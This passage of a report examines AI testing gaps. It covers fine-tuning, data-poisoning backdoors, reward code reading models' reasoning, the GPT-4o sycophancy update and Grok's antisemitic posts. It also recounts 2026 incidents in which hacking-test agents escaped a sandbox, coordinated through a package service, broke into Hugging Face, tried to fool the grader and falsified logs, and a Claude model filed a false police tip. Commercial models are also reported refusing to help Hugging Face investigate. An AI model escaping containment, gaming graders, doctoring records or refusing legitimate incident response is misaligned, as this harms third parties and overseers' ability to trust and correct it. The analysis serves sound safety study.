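Emergent misalignment fits the categories less well. Praise for Nazi ideology, which Betley's models sometimes gave, would presumably count as hate, and advice to hire a killer would presumably count as violence or an illegal act. But neither list has a category for deceiving users. Betley's team also obtained working fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. Either OpenAI's checks at the time let those models through, or the researchers had some special arrangement.

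Neither list covers prompt injection. An insurer that connects its fine-tuned model to a mailbox would want to know whether the model still resists hidden instructions as well as the original did. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations, which makes sense for questions that depend on how they use the model. But a small company that needed only 50 examples to train a model may not have anyone who knows how to test it for prompt injection.

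### Why current system cards have so little to report

The September system cards apparently include no tests of customers' fine-tuned versions, but this omission is less damning than it seems, at least for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lists only three versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning, the standard method, so customers can't fine-tune GPT-6 Astra that way.

A report on the fine-tuning service itself would be a better place to publish how many models OpenAI tests, how many fail and in which categories. OpenAI's guide explains the procedure but gives none of these figures.

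Outsiders can't easily find out how many of the hundreds of thousands of models that customers have fine-tuned are less safe than the originals. Microsoft says that models trained with one of its fine-tuning options are available only to the customer and that nobody can download them. This protects the customer's business data, but it also means that academics have to train their own models for experiments, which show only what fine-tuning can do.

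### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI thoroughly tested fine-tuned versions of its model gpt-oss and published the results. Because gpt-oss has open weights, anyone can download it and train it further without going through a service, and OpenAI can't screen that training or withdraw the model afterwards. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that a rigorous assessment of such a release should cover ways malicious people could modify the model, including by fine-tuning.

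Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They criticise earlier evaluations of open models for testing only the version the developer released, which closely resembles the critics' complaint about system cards. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and used OpenAI's own training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

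The refusals were easy to remove. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while the model stayed about as capable on general tests. Further training in biology raised many of its scores, partly because it no longer refused. Even so, it beat OpenAI's o3 on only one of the four internal biology tests, by a single point. On tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

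Training for hacking raised scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. They thought that many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

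OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, and the results contributed to the decision to release it. Wallace and colleagues admit that they used little training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get further. They also did not give competing open models the same training, which probably makes those models look less dangerous than they are. These results are for a model from 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking, and a new open model might not pass the same test as easily.

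This study is evidence against the claim that developers ignore fine-tuning, since OpenAI put considerable resources into testing it and used the results in a release decision. But it supports the claim that effort is concentrated, because both areas it tested are headline dangers. The team could have studied how fine-tuning affects ordinary customers by training gpt-oss on some harmless datasets and rerunning the usual safety tests. Qi's group had done this kind of experiment two years earlier with far fewer resources, but Wallace and colleagues don't report one.

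The choice was defensible because OpenAI could not have recalled a model that turned out to help people make biological weapons. The company's safety framework also tracks only three areas, and the team left out the third, self-improvement, because they thought the model was nowhere near the High threshold. When a framework lists the dangers that count, testers can carefully examine an ordinary pathway such as fine-tuning and still look only for those dangers.

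### A service that is closing

OpenAI has restricted fine-tuning since these studies appeared. It closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new organisations on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it stopped new training for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop new training for everyone else. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, about a week after new training ends.

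OpenAI also plans to shut down its own evaluation tools on 30 November 2026 and now directs customers to Promptfoo. Customers who follow the advice to test their fine-tuned models therefore have to move their tests to another product.

According to Tessl, a software company, OpenAI told developers by email that newer models reduce the need for fine-tuning, so safety does not appear to be the stated reason for the closure. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (February 2026) still encouraged businesses to fine-tune models, so other providers have not necessarily followed OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's former customers may turn to open-weight models, which they can train on their own computers without anyone screening the data or the result.

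### Neglected, or sparsely reported?

Academics do test fine-tuning. They identified the main problem within months of OpenAI opening its service, and later work on emergent misalignment was published in Nature. Providers built automatic checks into their services but report little about fine-tuning risks.

There is also little evidence of harm. The studies show weaknesses in models that researchers trained for the purpose, whereas the Drift case involved stolen records. But the public might never hear about a fine-tuned model that gives one user bad advice, so the lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring.

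The providers could clear up part of this without exposing anyone's data. Microsoft keeps only the final result for each model, deployable or not, but that is enough to calculate how many of its customers' models fail. A published failure rate would show whether the accidental damage that Qi's group found in 2023 is still common in the models that businesses train, though it wouldn't reveal faults that the checks miss.

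## Training data and product updates

Before customers can fine-tune a model, its developer pretrains it on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer then connects the model to a live product and keeps changing both.

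Faults can enter at each of these stages. Researchers have studied how an attacker might corrupt the training data, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each described a fault they introduced by mistake. Attacks and mistakes need different tests. A mistake usually shows up in ordinary use, so checking enough random samples has a good chance of finding it, but an attacker can design a fault to appear only under conditions that a tester is unlikely to try.

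### How many poisoned documents it takes

Anyone can publish a web page that ends up in a model's training data. Data poisoning means planting text in that data to teach the model something its developer doesn't want. An attacker might use it to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger phrase.

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, even that share would be more text than an attacker could realistically supply, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

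The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They normally used about 20 tokens, or fragments of words, per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

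The backdoor was supposed to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when the words in a text are less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably deteriorated. These are the results for 250 documents, with approximate rises from the charts that Anthropic published:

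| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned share | Rise in perplexity by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The attack worked at every model size, although the poisoned share of training data was less than a twentieth as large for the largest model as for the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, it failed at every size. A developer therefore can't rely on the volume of clean text to dilute the poison, at least for models in this size range.

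But the result doesn't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a current chatbot. The largest model in the study was well below frontier scale. Producing gibberish is also a low-stakes behaviour, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. According to Anthropic, earlier work found it harder to create backdoors that bypass safeguards or insert flaws into code. Souly and colleagues also didn't put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, which might remove a backdoor. In a smaller experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

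In one set of experiments that did involve harmful behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse dangerous requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Developers often get training examples of this kind from outside contractors, so an attacker might try to get hired by one. Souly and colleagues say researchers know less about how practical this would be than about poisoning the web.

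An ordinary safety evaluation would probably miss such a backdoor because nobody would type the trigger. Even a close guess might not help, since the fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally when researchers tried similar phrases. A developer can instead filter the data before training or search the finished model for hidden triggers. Anthropic thinks this gives defenders some advantage, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects it. That advantage only helps developers that do the inspection. Anthropic also says the attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training set at all.

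Anthropic inspects at least some of its training data. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes monitoring during reinforcement learning and filters for the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. The company tested a key part of the monitoring on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that Betley's team had produced by narrow training. The monitor reliably flagged all of these datasets. The test also included reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough for Anthropic to treat them as a severe issue.

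Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite records of hacks that the monitor had caught, to make them harder to detect. After a single rewrite, none of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% fell below it. Anthropic considers that condition unrealistically hostile.

This red teaming of a data pipeline is evidence against the claim that developers leave such pipelines untested. It is less informative about poisoned web pages, because the testers already knew what kind of bad data they were looking for. Anthropic says it has measures against most poisoning attacks but cannot definitively rule them out.

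### Reasoning exposed to the reward code

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of planned cheating or deception. It is useful evidence only if the developer has not rewarded the model for making its reasoning look good. A model that is penalised whenever its reasoning mentions cheating might stop cheating, or might continue without mentioning it.

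Anthropic already had a rule against training on a model's chain of thought. In December 2025 it added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had continued to follow this rule. The following April, in the report on Mythos Preview, it disclosed that a technical error had broken the rule. The code that scores the model's attempts had been able to read its reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

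The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 7.8% of episodes in the training of Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic doesn't know how much the training error changed the models, but thinks it may have affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down, or to keep a secret while it works. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without being detected. When the models wrote long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. This increase may be unrelated to the error. A comparison with Opus 4.6 couldn't isolate the error's effect, because both models were trained with it.

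Before training, Anthropic examined its training environments, each of which combines a task with a way of scoring it, for opportunities to cheat and for instructions that didn't match what the scoring rewarded. It found and fixed numerous problems, but the review evidently included no effective check that the reward code received only the information it was supposed to have.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that someone could have found the error by looking at 100 random samples of what the reward code received. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of samples contain the fault, the chance that 100 random ones all miss it is

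$$0.92^{100} \approx 0.00024$$

or about one in 4,000. The person looking would have needed to know that exposed reasoning was a problem. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, also suggests an automatic test that changes the reasoning, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the score moves. It estimates that noticing the fault in the 4.6 models would have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken one person a couple of weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, as Redwood admits.

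Random sampling can miss problems even without an attacker. Opus 4.6 had an earlier, separate error that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples. A random audit of 100 samples would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood thinks this smaller error could still have affected the model's behaviour because it was concentrated near the end of training.

The case involves both kinds of risk that the critics separate, because an ordinary technical mistake weakened a method for detecting loss of control, a high-profile danger. A developer could spend a great deal on tests for deceptive models and get misleading results because of a mistake in how it passed data to a scoring program. The damage was probably limited, since Anthropic's safety case relied little on the model's written reasoning. But Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, so Redwood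 warns that later models might inherit some of the effect.

Redwood guesses that this happened because many groups were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure that all of them kept the reasoning hidden. Prestige could also have something to do with it, since a surprising attack makes a better paper than an audit does. In the poisoning study, researchers trained 72 models to demonstrate an attack that nobody is known to have carried out on a commercial chatbot, while a much cheaper audit of the reward code either didn't happen or didn't work.

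Anthropic said that its errors, including this one, posed no significant safety risk in a model of this ability, but that the same standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models". Its account of the exposed reasoning doesn't describe a new check to catch similar errors. Still, the company disclosed the error, its approximate size and which models it affected, which is more than the public usually learns about an internal pipeline.

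### A ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

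By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions for the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested individually. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a reward signal in training. Training already balanced several such signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, so a new one could reduce the influence of the rest. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

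OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared test questions, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. If people rate flattery highly, a flattering model will do well in both training and the A/B test, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The company needed a measurement that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

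Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that counted towards the decision to launch, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

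OpenAI's description of its process comes close to what the critics allege. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception were used more to track progress. The company also admitted that its review of general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it tracked, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

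But the failure appeared in the chat window, the surface testers had examined most, and anyone could have seen it in an ordinary conversation. So testing a surface heavily doesn't ensure that testers look for every kind of harm there.

OpenAI explained the gap by saying that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. That sounds more like slowness than a preference for prestigious risks, although a company is unlikely to cite prestige publicly. The extent of the harm is also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health, but it didn't report harm to any particular person from those few days.

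Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to give more weight to hands-on testing. The mental health benchmark in its 2026 system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra suggests that OpenAI remained interested in personal conversations, though one benchmark can't show whether it would now overrule favourable user ratings.

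### Old instructions in Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X when users mention it. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted a series of antisemitic comments. Some of its replies contained unprompted Nazi references, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that xAI temporarily took the bot offline and deleted some of the posts, and that Turkey banned it for insulting the country's president. Unlike the poisoning study, this was a public failure that affected the company and its users.

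xAI blamed a change to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that prepares what the model receives. The change went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and stayed active for 16 hours. It added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's input. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI considered responsible, which told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. When it answered a hateful thread, these instructions pushed it to continue in the same spirit.

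The company said that the fault was independent of the underlying model, but there are reasons to doubt that this was the whole explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI separately updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that Grok's training probably played a role. On 12 July, Musk wrote in a post quoted by Maginative that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

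These accounts are compatible if the instructions triggered the behaviour and the model's training made it easy to trigger. xAI said it identified the three lines through experiments, including ablations, which usually involve removing parts to see what changes. Such experiments can show that the lines contributed to the behaviour. To rule out the model as a cause, xAI would have had to give the same lines to differently trained models and get similar posts.

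Some users probably provoked Grok on purpose. Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts", which left it open to manipulation. But no attacker made the code change, and Grok wrote some of the posts without being provoked.

xAI did have system-level tests, at least by its own account. It said that it evaluates each new model alone, then connects it to the bot and tests the combination, including the special instructions and tools, with red teaming as part of the process. This is more or less what critics of model-only testing ask for. The company also said that it follows standard test procedures before it releases changes to the bot. Either this change bypassed them or the tests failed to reveal its effect, and xAI didn't explain which.

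A much simpler check might have been enough. Before each release, a program could compare the full instructions the model receives with the version staff approved, and stop the release if they differ. Nobody would have to judge what counts as extremism, and the check would work for any model.

xAI had reason to want such a check, because in May it had blamed an "unauthorized modification" for an earlier episode of offensive replies. It promised then that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), sent by US lawmakers after the July posts, asks which of those measures the company had actually put in place. Controls on who may edit the main prompt might not have helped in July if the outdated lines came in through other code. Publishing the prompt, which xAI also promised in May and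 again in July, has the same limitation, since readers can't see text that the software adds later.

After the July posts, xAI removed the outdated code and restructured the system. The company tested the repaired bot on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong, and said it had added monitoring and new pre-release procedures.

Within a week, xAI reported another fault, in its newest model, Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler" (Willison, 2025). xAI changed the prompts again. The unwanted text came from a search result, so checking the approved instructions would not have caught this fault. Testers would have had to ask the question with live search switched on, and repeat it as the web changed.

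## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A developer can avoid surprises from live web search by testing a model without internet access. OpenAI tried this in July 2026 when it measured how well several of its models could hack. The models escaped the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. So a test of a high-profile danger failed through the evaluation infrastructure, meaning the computers, software services and credentials that a developer uses to run its tests.

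The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model has to exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Many copies of a model work on the tasks at once as separate agents, each in its own sandbox. The agents aren't supposed to communicate with each other. OpenAI had switched off several safeguards, as Anthropic does in its biological tests.

### The package service

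The agents needed to install ordinary software packages. Instead of letting them contact public registries directly, OpenAI gave them access to its own installation of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that this was partly meant to reduce contact with the outside world. But the service itself could reach the internet, and many agents used the same credentials for it, so it linked them to the internet and to one another.

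The first signs of trouble came during training in May. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach them through the package service, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent with a missing file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload the file. More agents found the notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May some had also used it to reach the internet.

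The tasks were impossible because the exercises were broken, which OpenAI had not intended. In training, some agents earned rewards for getting round similar obstacles by improper means. OpenAI later found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs for an internal research model, which later carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers could use, played a smaller part.

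### Warnings and responses

On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the package service. OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected probing of the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run need not stop |
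| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the package service crashed, and staff found an unauthorised administrator | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of credentials linked to the package service | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected the two incidents on 20 July |

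Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion two weeks later. On 5 July OpenAI stopped the activity and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board, but agents were back on the internet within two days by a route that the repairs had not closed.

The more serious failure was probably that information didn't pass between groups of staff. The staff who investigated the June alert had worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for the next response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. They repaired compromised software without realising that hundreds of agents might try to compromise it again.

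### Three days inside Hugging Face

By 10 July the agents were searching the internet for anything that might help them with ExploitGym. One found Hugging Face users' access credentials, already exposed in a public dataset, and shared 14 of them on a new message board.

The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents got in through the systems Hugging Face uses to process uploaded datasets. They ran code on 41 of the processing servers, collected credentials for other internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

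Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, the company was still checking whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data. It had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, so this was realised harm, though much less than Binance or Drift's customers suffered. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

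Hugging Face uses language models to search its security logs for signs of trouble, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. It then had AI agents analyse a record of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company could tell that an autonomous system had attacked it, but not whose models the system used.

After another developer's hacking test harmed Hugging Face, commercial AI models refused to help the company analyse the attack. The models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone planning one, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers. Safeguards against cyberattacks, a high-profile danger, had hindered ordinary incident response.

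The two companies connected their investigations through evidence each had collected separately. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of the credentials and had come across the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

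Meanwhile, the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster and could read internal secrets. That activity triggered the alert that led OpenAI to discover the Hugging Face intrusion, almost a week after it had ended.

### Safeguards that customers had and the test did not

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several protections that the company's commercial products had and these tests lacked: classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions and surrounding software that encourage the model to stay within its task, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI also monitored models' chains of thought during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations.

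OpenAI had a good reason to leave out the classifiers, because they would have blocked the test itself. That reason doesn't apply to the monitors, since a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person does not lower the agent's score. OpenAI could have measured the models' full ability and watched them at the same time.

OpenAI later tested how much the missing protections might have helped. ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

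These results are encouraging, but they probably slightly overstate how well the monitors would have performed in early July, because OpenAI had since studied the incident and improved their ability to detect this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the run continued after the tool raised the alarm on 27 June.

OpenAI now expects people who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also requires monitoring of reasoning in all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning runs that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate METR review, published in October 2026, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

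### What METR found in the transcripts

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

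The agents that sought outside help usually had tasks that could not be solved as set. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym had said that some tasks might be impossible. Removing every unsolved task would have made the test less useful, because a capability test needs problems that current models can't solve. But OpenAI could have given the agents an acceptable way to report that a task seemed broken. It now trains models to report such tasks.

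OpenAI describes the agents mainly as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR thinks most of them attacked Hugging Face primarily to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

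Many agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking a real company was outside their task, but most of them continued anyway. A few refused to take part. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Developers can't rely on agents to report each other's misconduct, even when some of them object to it.

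METR also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained false output that an agent had inserted, though all the examples it noticed were small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Either way, developers who rely on logs to detect misbehaviour need at least one copy that the agents can't access.

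METR acknowledges limits to its investigation. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, so it did not verify OpenAI's claims about what production protections would have achieved.

### Poor isolation or dangerous skill?

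Much of the incident looks like a conventional security failure. Agents shared credentials, a service inside the sandbox could reach the internet, and an early observation didn't get to the people who needed it. When agents broke further into OpenAI's cluster on 19 July, they used an operating system flaw that was already public. Elastic calls the path through Hugging Face "familiar" and says its existing rules cover this sort of behaviour. Elastic sells intrusion detection software, so it has an interest in saying this, but Hugging Face did detect the attack from its security logs.

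On this reading, OpenAI needed separate credentials, tighter network limits, and staff with the authority to stop a job, as does any company that runs untrusted software. None of these measures depends on knowing how well a model can hack.

On the other reading, the models' skill made a tolerable weakness dangerous. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and Hugging Face's systems, and combined them into an attack across several companies' infrastructure. A weaker model with the same shared credentials would probably have installed its packages and failed its tasks. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. If so, it needed better evidence about its models' abilities, which hacking evaluations are supposed to provide.

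Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, and OpenAI uses the same phrase. The company has some interest in stressing how new the attack was, since an unprecedented attack sounds harder to prevent than one that followed an alert. But it also accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

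The models' skill explains why the package service became dangerous in 2026, but it is a weaker excuse for the sandbox, because OpenAI ran the test to find out how capable the models were. A developer has to choose the containment before it knows the score, so it should assume that the score might be high. By July OpenAI also had evidence of what agents could do, since they had already reached the internet in May and taken over the package service in June.

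Skill also doesn't explain why the agents attacked. If ChatGPT's ordinary instructions can reduce the behaviour a hundredfold, the models' tendency to leave their task mattered as well as their ability to do so. Some of that tendency seems to have had a mundane cause, broken training exercises.

The incident is strong evidence for the critics' claim of neglect, but it doesn't fit the claim perfectly, because OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. Still, OpenAI had protected its commercial products more heavily than the environment where it ran its most dangerous models. The incident doesn't support moving effort from hacking tests to infrastructure, because hacking tests can't be run safely without secure infrastructure.

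### Anthropic searches its own logs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

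These models did not need a sophisticated escape because Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for Anthropic, had left the test machines connected to the internet after a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access and was in a simulation, so Claude generally treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. It got into them through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

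This weakens the view that it takes advanced skill to make a faulty test environment dangerous. Fairly ordinary hacking was enough, given an open connection and false instructions. Someone could have found the fault before the first run by trying to open a public website from the test machine.

The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic rightly warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

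Anthropic found the problem by searching stored logs, although such logs can expose users' secrets when they leak. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses a fourth incident, from January, that the first review missed because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR.

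The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The January incident had been in the logs for about seven months before anyone examined them properly. Live monitoring could have raised an alarm during the test.

The sequence also complicates the claim that safety evaluations favour prestigious risks. A widely reported incident at a competitor prompted Anthropic to check a mundane part of its own operation, much as Wiz had looked into DeepSeek because it was famous.

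Some tests need internet access, so cutting it off isn't always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access. In such tests, the controls have to limit what the model does with the connection.

### A false tip to the police

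In October Anthropic reported other failures by Claude, most of which arose from ordinary work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

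The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. On 18 July it had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

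The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the submission. The delay did little damage because the spam filter had worked. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent more than two months treating an invented lead as real.

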